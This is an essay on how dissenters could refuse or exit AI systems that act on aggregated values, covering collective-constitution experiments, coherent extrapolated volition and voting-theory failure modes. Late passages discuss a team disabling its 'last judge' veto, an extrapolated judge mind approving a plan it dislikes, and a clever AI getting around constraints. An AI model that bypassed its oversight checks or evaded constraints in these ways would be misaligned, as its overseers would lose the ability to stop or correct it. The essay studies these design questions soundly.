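# Opting Out of a Collective Value System Run by AI: Dissent, Exemption, Exit and Secession

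## What a collective value system is, and five ways to refuse it

A collective value system is an AI system, or a set of them, that acts for a whole population on values drawn from many people. To build one, somebody has to write a *value specification*, a statement of the aims and rules on which the system acts. Any procedure for turning many people's separate values into that single statement is *aggregation*. Examples include holding a referendum, averaging survey answers, keeping only the rules that nearly everybody accepts and, less obviously, training a model on pooled ratings from thousands of people who disagree with each other. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, calls this last kind implicit and argues for explicit procedures instead, such as a vote under a known rule, because people can audit and dispute them.

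Whatever the procedure, some people will reject all or part of its result. What these *dissenters* can do depends a good deal on how far the system reaches.

### A company's rulebook

Companies that make general-purpose AI assistants publish rulebooks for them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its rulebook the Model Spec, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the Model Spec rests on five values: a model should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has a constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced the current text in January as a crucial part of the model's training. The company describes the document, *Claude’s Constitution*, as the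 final authority on its vision for Claude.

Both are value specifications, but neither was decided by a public vote. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications inside those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within what is left. Both companies have, however, experimented with asking the public for input.

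Anthropic did so in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public participation in technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals that no set of rules could implement, leaving 275 statements.

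The researchers then grouped participants by how they had voted. Two opinion groups emerged, A and B, and each statement *s* got a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

The researchers scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that would agree with it and multiplying the shares. They did this to stop a large group from swamping a small one. Suppose group A contains 90% of the participants, and 95% of A but only half of group B like a statement. About 90% of all participants then agree with it, yet it scores only 0.475. The effective cut-off was 0.723, a number with no basis in democratic theory. The researchers reached it by going down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained, so as not to upset the training method. After they merged similar statements, 75 principles remained.

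The constitution left out statements that divided the two groups. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives two examples. One would have had the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have had it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. A model trained on the 75 principles that were included still receives requests in which liberty and the common good conflict, and it has to respond somehow. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

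The score also does little for dissenters scattered through the population, though it protects those who vote alike on many questions and so show up as a group. If a tenth of group A and a tenth of group B object to a statement, however fiercely, the statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The one with the public's principles did about as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. At the time, Claude itself used a constitution that Anthropic's employees had curated.

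OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) collected reactions to example answers from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may somewhat overstate how well the Spec matches participants' views, since the ranking model had itself been trained on human preference data.

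The researchers built their proposals from preferences that the crowd shared and left disagreements among participants to future research. They grant that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone" and suggest that later work could define several defaults for different value systems. Even the shared preferences were only advisory, and OpenAI made the final decision. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) covers two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt despite the crowd's support, one for tailored political content and one for erotica for adults.

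Both companies have continued to ask people for their views. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in, and Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a March 2026 study in which nearly 81,000 users described their hopes and fears about AI. That is far more people than 1,002, but they were not voting on rules.

This first case is fairly mild for a dissenter. She can complain, adjust the assistant within limits, or use a rival's product. She can also wait, because these texts change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision of the Spec on 18 August 2026, ten weeks before the current one.

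### A state that automates its decisions

Waiting is harder to accept when the system decides who gets a kidney. Freedman lists organ exchange, food donation and social services among the public-benefit areas where AI models already inform allocation decisions. A government could go further and run benefits, school places, medical queues and policing through systems built on one value specification. An organ-matching program has to rank patients, and whether it favors the youngest, the sickest or those who have waited longest is a question of values. A patient who disagrees with that choice has no other queue to join.

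LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling such a system "aligned" with human values leaves out the important questions of for whom, how closely and with what trade-offs. One example is predictive policing built on biased arrest records, where the most affected communities have the least access to correcting the model. LaCroix also expects conflicts of values to grow as systems become more general, spread into more uses and affect more kinds of people. This is a hypothesis about the structure of delegation, not a measurement, but it is hard to see why it would be wrong, since a rule that binds a continent will offend more people than the same rule in one household.

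### A superintelligence acting on everyone's extrapolated wishes

*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has the widest reach, though no existing system implements it. Under CEV, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) should do what people would want in common if they knew and understood more.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is for box B because he wants the diamond. Extrapolating a volition means working out what somebody would want under better conditions. Fred only needs to know where the diamond is, but coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the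 people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". "Coherent" means that the AI acts where humankind's extrapolated wishes converge and leaves options open where they do not.

Yudkowsky measures the distance between a person and their extrapolated wish by how hard it would be to explain the wish to them. At short distance, the person agrees as soon as they hear the explanation, while at medium distance they would need a long education first. At long distance, they find their own extrapolated wish incomprehensible. Someone who dissents from CEV may therefore be refusing something that, by the system's reckoning, she would endorse.

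In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed CEV as the starting point for a superintelligence, but that is no longer the proposal. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, anybody's first advanced AI should carry out some limited task instead, and CEV might be a goal that a project's members could agree on for their second. This is because CEV gives an AI an open-ended mission to pursue on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited task, and because even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and loaded with values. In a note added to the entry in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for humans of ordinary intelligence to try at all. CEV is still the clearest description of a collective value system that includes everyone.

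### Five forms of refusal

Take a block of flats whose residents are considering a ban on pets.

If the building's bylaws require unanimity for new rules, one owner can block the pet ban by voting no, which is a *veto*. If the ban passes, she can argue against it at every annual meeting and gather signatures. That is *voice*, the attempt to change a system from inside. The residents can also keep the ban but let a blind neighbor have a guide dog. This is an *exemption*, which frees him from one rule but leaves him under all the others. A tenant who can't live without her cats can move out, which is individual *exit*. If the whole east wing breaks away, sets up its own residents' association and writes its own rules on animals, that is *secession*, in which a group leaves and then governs itself.

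These are ordered by how far each separates a person from the system, not by how much power it gives them. An owner with a veto stays in the building yet decides what all her neighbors may do, while a tenant who moves out decides only for herself. Voice may achieve nothing. An exemption requires someone to judge who deserves one, for example by admitting a guide dog but not cats. A secession raises the awkward question of who owns shared property, such as the boiler.

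All five ways to refuse have counterparts in AI systems. One person's objection might keep a rule out of the specification, or people might vote on rules, as the participants on Polis did. A patient might ask for a human to decide her case while the rest of the health service stays automated. A user can close an account, and a religious community might run its own assistant on its own specification.

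### What a right to leave is made of

"The right to leave" can mean more than one thing, though people speak of it as a single right. In 1913, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld noted that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations, and he distinguished them by what each implies for somebody else.

You have a *liberty* to leave if you have no duty to stay. A liberty puts no duty on anyone else. If two people spot the same coin on the pavement, each has a liberty to pick it up, and the faster one does not wrong the slower. Likewise, if users have only a liberty to quit an AI system, its operators wrong nobody by hiding the cancellation page and keeping the users' records. A *claim* against hindrance would forbid this, because a claim puts a duty on others. Whether they must only avoid interfering or must also help with the move is a separate question.

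A liberty and a claim together only let a person leave. Americans can move abroad without anyone stopping them, but the United States still taxes their income. To end that, they must renounce their citizenship. Hohfeld called the ability to change one's legal position by such an act a *power*. This element matters most to a dissenter because she wants to change which values govern her. Moving may not do that, since the ministry's system might still rank her in the queue for surgery wherever in the country she lives.

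The last is *immunity*, which means that nobody can bring you back. British workers who opt out of a workplace pension don't have it, because about every three years their employer must re-enroll them if they still qualify, and they have to opt out again. This is a small nuisance with a pension, but it would be a bigger one for a community that had built its schools and courts around its own values.

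A person can have some of the four elements without the others, so an offer of "exit" means little until one knows which of them it includes. Someone who closes an account with an AI company has the power to stop that company from serving her, but no power over the values of the assistant that her bank or hospital uses. Under CEV as Yudkowsky defines it, people would have a right to leave only if the extrapolated wishes of humankind included one. Hohfeld's terms describe legal relations rather than physical facts, so saying that a government lacks the power to bring you back means that a court would not uphold the attempt. There might be no court able to stop a superintelligence, in which case the immunity would have to be part of its value specification from the start.

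### Why this could be harder than leaving a club or a state

Someone who quits a chess club can spend her time elsewhere in town. Emigrating is harder, because another country has to admit her, but there are other countries. A system that acts on the whole world has no outside to move to. Leaving it could only mean living in some place, or some part of life, that the system leaves alone, and the leaver would depend on the system she rejects to keep doing so. Something similar happens on a smaller scale long before superintelligence. A person who never uses an AI assistant may still deal with an employer, an insurer and a tax office that all use the same one.

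The system can also change what people want. Arbital gives this as a reason why we can't simply ask an AI to predict what civilization will think in a thousand years and then act on the prediction, since the AI's own actions would affect the answer. This influence also means that, even with a right of exit, the number of people who leave is not good evidence of whether the rest are content. If few members leave a club, they most likely enjoy it. But if few people leave a system that has advised and taught them since childhood, we can't tell from that number whether they are content or the system has shaped their idea of contentment, which could happen without anyone intending it.

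A collective value system could also become permanent. Freedman asks readers to imagine that the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, the meeting that launched AI as a field, had succeeded, and that its members had aligned their machine with the values of their time and deployed it as widely as language models are now. People today would find those values repressive, but the machine would still be enforcing them. Freedman calls this value lock-in and thinks cost alone could cause it, because developers who find realignment expensive will put it off. Freedman proposes a jury of small models, each fitted to one person's preferences, that vote on the AI's answers. Developers can cheaply add new jurors as opinion changes. So far Freedman has tested this only with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Even if it works as hoped, the jury keeps the system in line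 with majority opinion, so it does little for someone whose views are always in the minority.

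## How combining people's values can turn against a dissenter

How badly someone needs a way out of a collective value system depends on what the system might do to her if she stays, which depends on the rule that combines her wishes with everyone else's. CEV is a good place to start because its design specifies what to do when people disagree.

### What CEV does with disagreement

Arbital uses pizza to illustrate CEV's rule that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. However long people thought about it, nearly all of them would want to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza topping. So the AI should prevent that and let people choose their own pizza. When people have to share a choice, as when two people want juice and the AI can bring only one kind, it should look for a kind that both like. If there is none, it should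 pick a kind that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and use something like a coin toss to decide who gets the better deal.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humankind might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%. It should also take less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act, so a small group that wants to be left alone is better placed than an equally small group that wants something done. Arbital gives the example of vegans, who shouldn't need to seize control of CEV to protect animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world of plenty, so a few people who care intensely should be enough to prevent it.

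An AI that acts only when people agree won't persecute a minority that some people want to protect, but it won't necessarily protect that minority from other people. Suppose that some people want the AI to protect an unpopular sect, others want it to persecute the sect, and most don't care. Because they don't agree, the AI does nothing, and it doesn't stop any neighbors who already persecute the sect.

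The rule about strong minorities is also less secure than it looks. By the end of his essay, Yudkowsky no longer counted it as a fixed part of CEV's starting design. He reasoned that a rule requiring compromise would be almost impossible to repeal, since people would have to compromise over the repeal. He therefore thought a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite the whole starting design. A dissenter could fairly worry that her protection would be among the first things removed.

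Yudkowsky himself considers a bad case in which only 20% of people turn out to be kind after extrapolation. The other 80% might pass a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. The rule wouldn't harm the voters, and only the 20% who care about fairness would object, so it would pass. The 80% might also take away the vote of the 20%, or make sure they grow up selfish too. He calls this "a real possibility".

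Yudkowsky opposes writing a bill of rights into the design because the programmers would be imposing their own morality on everyone. He says that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that humankind's extrapolated wishes would produce their own bill of rights. He also rejects starting with an AI that gives each individual her own wish, because a collective system can later turn itself into an individual one but not the other way round. Starting with the collective system is a reasonable precaution against a permanent mistake by the programmers, but it offers little to a libertarian minority, since the system would become individual only if the collective result called for it. Yudkowsky accepts that he might turn out to belong to that minority.

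Yudkowsky thinks CEV has no moral authority, and he would feel no duty to move his opinions toward it. On this view, a person who disagrees with the outcome doesn't have to think herself mistaken, but the AI still acts on the collective opinion.

### A narrow majority with a mild wish

CEV's protection for minorities depends on how strongly people feel, so a rule that ignores strength of feeling lacks that protection. One such rule in voting theory is a Condorcet rule, which always picks the option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote, if there is one. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, asks what a powerful AI would do under a Condorcet rule if it worked exactly as designed.

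Suppose 51% of people agree about everything, including a slight preference, all else equal, for the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. In a majority vote, hurting them beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI does it. It makes no difference that the victims are horrified and the majority barely cares. Letting people vote on lotteries over outcomes doesn't help, because the winning lottery gives the majority its favorite outcome every time.

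Elections for ordinary offices don't usually end this way. Persecuting half a country can start a civil war, and people who only mildly want to do it won't take that risk. Cederborg points out that an all-powerful AI would remove the risk and the burden, so a rule's good record in human elections is weak evidence of how it would work here.

A majority that agrees about everything is an extreme assumption. Real majorities shift from one issue to the next, so a member of a 51% majority has reason to fear being in the minority later. Cederborg suggests that extrapolation and clever AI advisers might make solid majorities more likely, particularly if many people value sharing the majority's values for its own sake. This is speculation, but the argument doesn't depend on such a majority being likely. It shows that nothing in the rule would restrain one. The group-aware score from the Polis experiment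 would stop the attack, because it gives zero to any proposal that nobody in one of two opinion groups accepts.

### One person against eight billion

To let strong wishes outweigh mild ones, an AI has to compare the strength of different people's wishes. It can't rely on asking them how strongly they feel, because anyone could exaggerate. One proposal gives each person a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and then rescales these functions so that all have the same variance, a standard measure of how spread out numbers are. The AI adds up everyone's rescaled numbers for each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest total.

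Cederborg imagines Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and finds all the others equally worthless. If there are *n* possible outcomes, Bob's list has a single 1 and *n* − 1 zeros. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is

√(*n* − 1) / *n*, or about 1/√*n*

Rescaling divides Bob's numbers by this tiny amount, which leaves a gap of about √*n* between the outcome he wants and the rest. Someone who likes half of the outcomes and dislikes the other half has a standard deviation of 1/2, so her gap is only 2.

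With 100 outcomes, Bob's gap is about 10, and he counts for as much as five ordinary people. With 10²² outcomes, his gap is 10¹¹. Even if 8 billion people all oppose him, their gaps add up to only 1.6 × 10¹⁰, and Bob wins by about six to one. He needs fewer than 10²² outcomes to win, and 68 independent yes-or-no questions about how to arrange the world produce enough combinations.

Two related methods measure spread differently, one by the average distance from the median and the other by the average difference between pairs of outcomes. Cederborg notes that Bob wins under both. He needs fewer outcomes to win, because his gap grows in proportion to *n* rather than to its square root.

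Few people are as single-minded as Bob, but one is enough to cause the problem. Ordinary people lack his advantage because a vast number of outcomes would nearly satisfy them. Someone who wants a world of pleasant lives will hardly mind if one front door is green instead of blue. Bob wants one exact successor AI to take over and considers all other designs equally bad. Researchers developed the rescaling methods largely for a different task, in which one person weighs several moral theories and chooses among a handful of actions. In that task, a theory that values only one option gains little, and it would be odd for a theory to imply that the AI should hurt another theory.

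A simpler option would be to let everyone's numbers run from 0 to 1, which would give Bob no more weight than anybody else. This scale also helps the 49% in the Condorcet case. If the attack costs each victim the full 1, each member of the majority would have to gain more than 0.96 for the attack to win, so a mild wish would not be enough. But the scale protects smaller minorities less. Against a minority of 10%, the other 90% would need to gain only about 0.11 each.

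### A parliament with a random dictator

An AI could avoid comparing people's feelings by having the people bargain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a *moral parliament* for a person unsure which ethical theory is right. Imaginary delegates for the theories negotiate over what to do, and each can use its limited influence on the questions it cares about most. Yudkowsky borrowed the idea for CEV, with delegates for people instead of theories.

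Any bargain depends on the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Here the delegates negotiate as though failure would lead to a lottery that makes one of them dictator. This solves the problem of a narrow majority with a mild wish to hurt the minority. If the 51% insist on hurting the 49%, they face a 49% chance that a victim becomes dictator and ignores their interests, so they drop the wish.

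It also gives power to people who want to do harm. Arbital now carries Yudkowsky's version of Cederborg's argument. Let a good future be worth 1 to most people and an empty one 0, and suppose that 1% of the population wants to create a hell for everyone else, a hell 100 times as bad as the good future is good. If talks fail, the other 99% can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

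This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would rather give the 1% the entire future if the 1% drop their demand for hell.

A smaller group has less leverage, but still far more than its share. If one person in a thousand wants this hell, the disagreement point for the others is 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, and they would give up as much as a tenth of the future to avoid it. A harmless group of the same size, which would only use everything for itself if it won the lottery, could get about a thousandth. In Cederborg's summary, the more harm somebody wants to do, the more power she gets. This applies to people who really want to do harm, while those who only pretend to are making threats, which are also a problem in any negotiation over the terms of leaving.

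The model relies on an assumed figure for how much worse the worst possible future is than the best is good, and nobody knows the true figure. If the worst were only as bad as the best is good, the 1% could extract about 2% of the future, which is far short of a takeover. But a superintelligence could inflict any harm that physics allows, so it would be reckless to assume that the two are about equal.

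In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the disagreement point. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem wasn't smart enough to implement CEV, and that this might include him. His concession leaves the parliament without a disagreement point. Cederborg observes that simply removing the lottery wouldn't work, because a solid 51% would again be certain to win and have no reason to bargain.

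### Changes that harm nobody

One could instead keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for *Pareto improvements*, changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Hell for 99% of people is not a Pareto improvement, so the hateful group could no longer bargain by threatening it.

Cederborg argues that with billions of people, no change would be permitted, because any change would leave someone worse off. Two people are enough to rule out everything the AI might do. For example, a fanatic might believe that any AI powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and that a world run by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world with no such AI. If the AI punishes a heretic who objects to punishment, she is worse off. If it doesn't, the fanatic is worse off by his own standards, however many gifts the AI offers him.

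Somebody who merely resents heretics is easier to satisfy. Suppose he minds each loaf a heretic receives as much as he enjoys one himself. If the AI bakes 30 loaves, gives one to each of ten heretics and gives him the other 20, everyone gains. The split is a Pareto improvement, though it is hardly fair and rewards him for his spite. Only a fanatic who would refuse any amount of compensation blocks every Pareto improvement.

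He might no longer refuse after extrapolation. He would know far more, including whether the religion he defends is true, and "heresy" might no longer mean anything to him. He may also be less rigid than he sounds, since he already lives alongside heretics and trades with them. People disagree about morality partly because they have seen and thought about different things, and extrapolation would reduce those differences.

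This may be true of most fanatics, but the reply works only if it is true of all of them. If one person in a million kept such a view, about 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion would hold it. More knowledge wouldn't necessarily change their minds, because "they deserve it" can be a basic value rather than a factual error. An extrapolation thorough enough to remove every fanatic's convictions could also remove a peaceful dissenter's, and she might find that her extrapolated self had voted for the thing she rejects.

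### Two readers and one book

All the cases so far involve cruelty, obsession or astronomical numbers. The economist Amartya Sen found a conflict between liberty and agreement that can arise with only two people and a book. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) starts from the idea that some things are nobody else's business. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white, and it should let you sleep on your belly even if a nosy majority thinks you must sleep on your back.

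No rule that ranks outcomes consistently can meet all three of Sen's conditions. The first asks for very little liberty. For each of at least two people, there must be at least one pair of outcomes that the rule ranks as that person does. The second is the *Pareto principle*, which ranks one outcome above another whenever everybody prefers it. The third is that the rule must work whatever people prefer.

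To see why, take a man called Prude, a man called Lewd and one copy of a racy novel. Prude would like nobody to read it. If someone must, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because the thought of Prude's discomfort delights him, and he would rather read it himself than waste it. From best to worst, their rankings are:

- Prude: nobody reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads
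- Lewd: Prude reads, Lewd reads, nobody reads

Each man's liberty decides one comparison, and their agreement decides the third.

| Comparison | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lewd reads or nobody reads | Lewd, since it concerns only his reading | Lewd reads is better |
| Nobody reads or Prude reads | Prude, since it concerns only his reading | Nobody reads is better |
| Prude reads or Lewd reads | Both, since they agree | Prude reads is better |

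Together, these results form a cycle. Lewd reading the book is better than nobody reading it, which is better than Prude reading it, which is better than Lewd reading it. Whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it.

Prude and Lewd agree only that it would be better for Prude to read the book than for Lewd to read it. An AI that acts wherever people agree would therefore rule out the outcome in which each man does as he likes about his own reading. A person can thus lose control of her private life because of a preference she shares with everyone else.

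A deal between the two men might make this less troubling, but someone would have to enforce it. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes a version of the story in which they agree that Prude alone will read the book. If both freely consent, the deal doesn't seem to violate either man's liberty. But Prude would still rather nobody read the book, so once Lewd has given up his turn, Prude will be tempted not to read it. Somebody would have to watch him read. An AI could do that easily, but the monitoring would intrude on his privacy.

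### Ignoring wishes about other people

The circle arises because each man cares about what the other reads. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of preference in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, a *personal* preference is about what I do or get, while an *external* preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that equal respect for people requires counting only personal preferences, because counting external ones amounts to counting some people twice.

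Suppose two equally ill patients need the last dose of a medicine, and ten healthy neighbors want the first patient to have it because they like her family. If the neighbors' wishes count, eleven people support her claim and one supports the other patient's. The second patient then loses the medicine for being unpopular, which seems wrong whether or not we call it "double counting." One can argue that nobody is counted twice, since each neighbor has one say and has chosen to use it for somebody else.

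Dworkin's rule solves the problem of the novel. Prude's personal preference is not to read it, and Lewd's is to read it. Everybody's remaining preferences now put Lewd reading and Prude not reading first, which removes the circle. The rule would also exclude the preferences of the spiteful 51%, who want a hell for others, and of the fanatic, because those preferences are about other people's lives. It wouldn't fix the scaling problem, however. If Bob wanted one exact life for himself out of 10²² possible lives, his wish would be entirely personal, and rescaling would still inflate it.

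Ignoring external preferences sometimes means passing over an outcome that everybody prefers. In the case of the novel, both men would rather have had Prude read it. For a dissenter, that drawback may well be worth accepting.

A harder problem is that some external preferences are kind. The vegans who were supposed to protect animals under CEV have an external preference, and so do the 20% who object to torturing artificial beings. If the AI ignores such wishes, animals and artificial beings lose their defenders, unless they are themselves counted as members of the population. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats altruistic and antisocial preferences together, as a separate issue from external preferences in general. One could keep the altruistic wishes and discard the hostile ones, but someone would have to decide which are which, and the fanatic would call his own wish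 altruistic because he thinks punishment is good for the heretic's soul.

Chang also lists personal preferences that rest on external ones. Prude might say that he only wants to live in a town where nobody reads such books. This is a wish about where he lives, but it also concerns what everyone else in town reads. An AI applying Dworkin's rule would have to examine the reasons behind people's wishes.

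Dworkin's later paper *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) compares two ways of defending an unpopular taste. The first is to argue that censorship would have worse consequences in the long run. The second is to argue that censorship wrongs the individual even if it would make the community better off. A dissenter who relies on the first argument is safe only while the calculation comes out in her favor. This matters more under an AI that can do the calculation well, because it would reduce the uncertainty that now makes people hesitate to censor.

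### Rights as control over one's own acts

Sen describes a right as a power to settle how society ranks two outcomes. Many of his critics think this description is wrong. *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) traces the alternative to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 described rights as fixing certain features of the world before society makes any choice. You decide the color of your walls, I decide the color of mine, and society chooses among the possibilities that remain.

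Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, illustrate the difference with an example from Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first mostly wants their shirts to match, and the second mostly wants them to differ. Neither knows what the other wants, so each chooses the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad. Given their full rankings, both choose white. The second person would have preferred to wear blue while the first wore white, so on Sen's account society has chosen an outcome that her right rules out. Yet she chose her own shirt and nobody interfered, so it seems odd to say that anyone violated her rights.

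On the alternative account, a right is a list of actions a person may take and a list of things others may not do to her in return. Economists call this the *game-form* approach because it resembles the rules of a game, set out before anyone knows what the players want. It suits a dissenter well in one respect, since she only needs others not to interfere and doesn't have to win a ranking or explain her preferences to an AI.

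The game-form approach doesn't remove Sen's conflict. Pattanaik and Xu note that with a single copy of the book, the problem is how a planner should allocate it. But the conflict remains if each man has his own copy. Lewd reads his and Prude doesn't, although both would have preferred that Prude read and Lewd didn't. Free choice has again produced an outcome that everybody ranks below another. Suzumura and Yoshihara acknowledge that the game-form approach doesn't claim to resolve the paradox, and they cite work that proves versions of the same impossibility for it.

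Sen replied by asking how society decides which actions belong on the list. Suzumura and Yoshihara show why that decision matters with an example of two passengers in a train compartment, one of whom smokes. If the rules allow smoking, the smoker lights up and the other passenger leaves, because she would rather move than breathe smoke. If smoking requires her permission, she refuses, and both stay in clean air. Each passenger acts freely under either set of rules, but the rules determine whether she has to leave or the smoker has to go without smoking.

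The train company can choose a rule itself, but people in a collective value system would have to choose the rights together before exercising them, so they would again need a way to combine their values. Suzumura and Yoshihara prove that, under certain conditions, there is a democratic way to make this first choice when everyone is self-interested. A fanatic is not self-interested in the relevant sense, so the result does not guarantee that such a method exists when one takes part.

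A list of forbidden actions can also leave out the reasons for those actions. Pattanaik and Xu observe that an employer may dismiss a worker, but not because of her religion, and a list of actions alone can't capture that difference. An automated state could let a dissenter worship as she likes and then rank her lower for housing because of her worship. To enforce her right, somebody would have to find out why the system ranked her there. Cederborg expects a clever AI to be good at getting around constraints anyway, so he thinks a person needs influence over the AI's goals for her.

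## A veto before launch, or over what the AI wants for you

The earliest time to refuse a collective value system is before it launches. A veto then can stop the whole system or cover only its goals for one person.

### One judge and one bit

When Yudkowsky proposed CEV in 2004, he considered letting the programmers preview the future their AI planned before they let it act, and asked "should the past have a veto over the future?" An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 would be horrified by some of our moral progress. Even most abolitionists, he notes, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Arbital has a similar story about ancient Greeks who build a CEV, look at the result and are dismayed that nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, they may miss a design fault that turns the world into paperclips.

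Yudkowsky's compromise is a *last judge*, one person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome and answers 1 for proceed or 0 for stop, but can't ask for changes. If the answer is 0, the programmers should learn nothing else, since they could use any further detail to adjust the AI toward their own tastes. One way to ensure this, in Arbital's example, is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. Looking at the outcome is also risky, because a simulated future might contain something that takes over the viewer's mind.

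"Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky writes. But people can steer with an off switch if they use it often enough. A team that keeps rejecting designs until it likes one has in effect chosen among them, and a choice among *N* designs gives it log₂ *N* bits of influence over the future. He would allow about three tries (1.6 bits) but thinks a team should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen (4 bits).

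The judge's task can be hard even if the AI works as intended. Yudkowsky imagines a future so devoted to individual liberty that even babies get their own wishes. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so the babies grow into something else. The judge must decide after seeing the weeping parents and reading wise philosophical arguments for leaving the babies alone. A tolerant judge might well let the AI run, and anyone chosen for accepting strange outcomes will accept some that dissenters find unbearable.

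Yudkowsky also says that until the launch, one can always refuse and leave humanity no worse off. This is true only if nobody else is about to launch something worse. *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* (Cederborg, 2023) describes a sensible team whose judge keeps answering "stop". The team suspects that the judge is faulty and fears that a rival will launch a terrible design first, so it disables the judge and goes ahead.

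Cederborg's judge is an extrapolated person, so the veto can also fail because the extrapolation goes wrong. Suppose the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, and their procedure starts from something that only resembles the intended judge, Steve. It produces a very intelligent mind that knows it doesn't come from a human. This mind dislikes the planned future but is even more uncomfortable blocking a human project, so it approves. Steve himself wouldn't have stopped the launch either, because he doesn't see the flaw in the plan. The designers can't fix this by requiring the extrapolated judge to endorse the procedure that produced it, since that could select for minds that don't understand what is wrong with the procedure.

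Even a judge who works perfectly may not help someone in a minority. If the designers have chosen a rule that is bad for her, a judge who catches only technical faults makes it more likely that she will live under that rule.

### A check by the people who built it

On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests giving a veto to everyone who contributed to the project. He has in mind a case in which 90% of humankind, after extrapolation, would happily make it legal to own artificial people as slaves. The check has five stages:

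1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth. If any extrapolated person worries about the coming check, the AI deletes the worry, so that nobody tailors the result to scrape through.
2. It extrapolates the wishes of the contributors alone, weighted by how much each contributed, and they accept or reject everyone's CEV. They can't edit it. The AI also removes any thought that they might do better by holding out for a later stage, because the question is whether the result is too horrible to allow.
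3. If they accept, the AI carries out everyone's CEV. If they reject it, the AI builds a fallback. It starts again from all living people but leaves out any part of their decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare.
4. The contributors accept or reject the fallback, again without strategic thoughts.
5. If they accept, the AI carries it out. If not, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

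Two yes-or-no votes can lead to only three results here, so the contributors get at most the 1.6 bits that Yudkowsky allowed in 2004.

He says the fallback has a kind of poetic justice, because somebody who would exclude everyone else if he could can't reasonably complain when others exclude him. But the test may miss some dangerous people and catch some harmless ones. A fanatic who wants to punish heretics for the good of their souls could pass, since he does care about their welfare in his way. A hermit who cares about nobody but would use unlimited power only to be left alone would fail.

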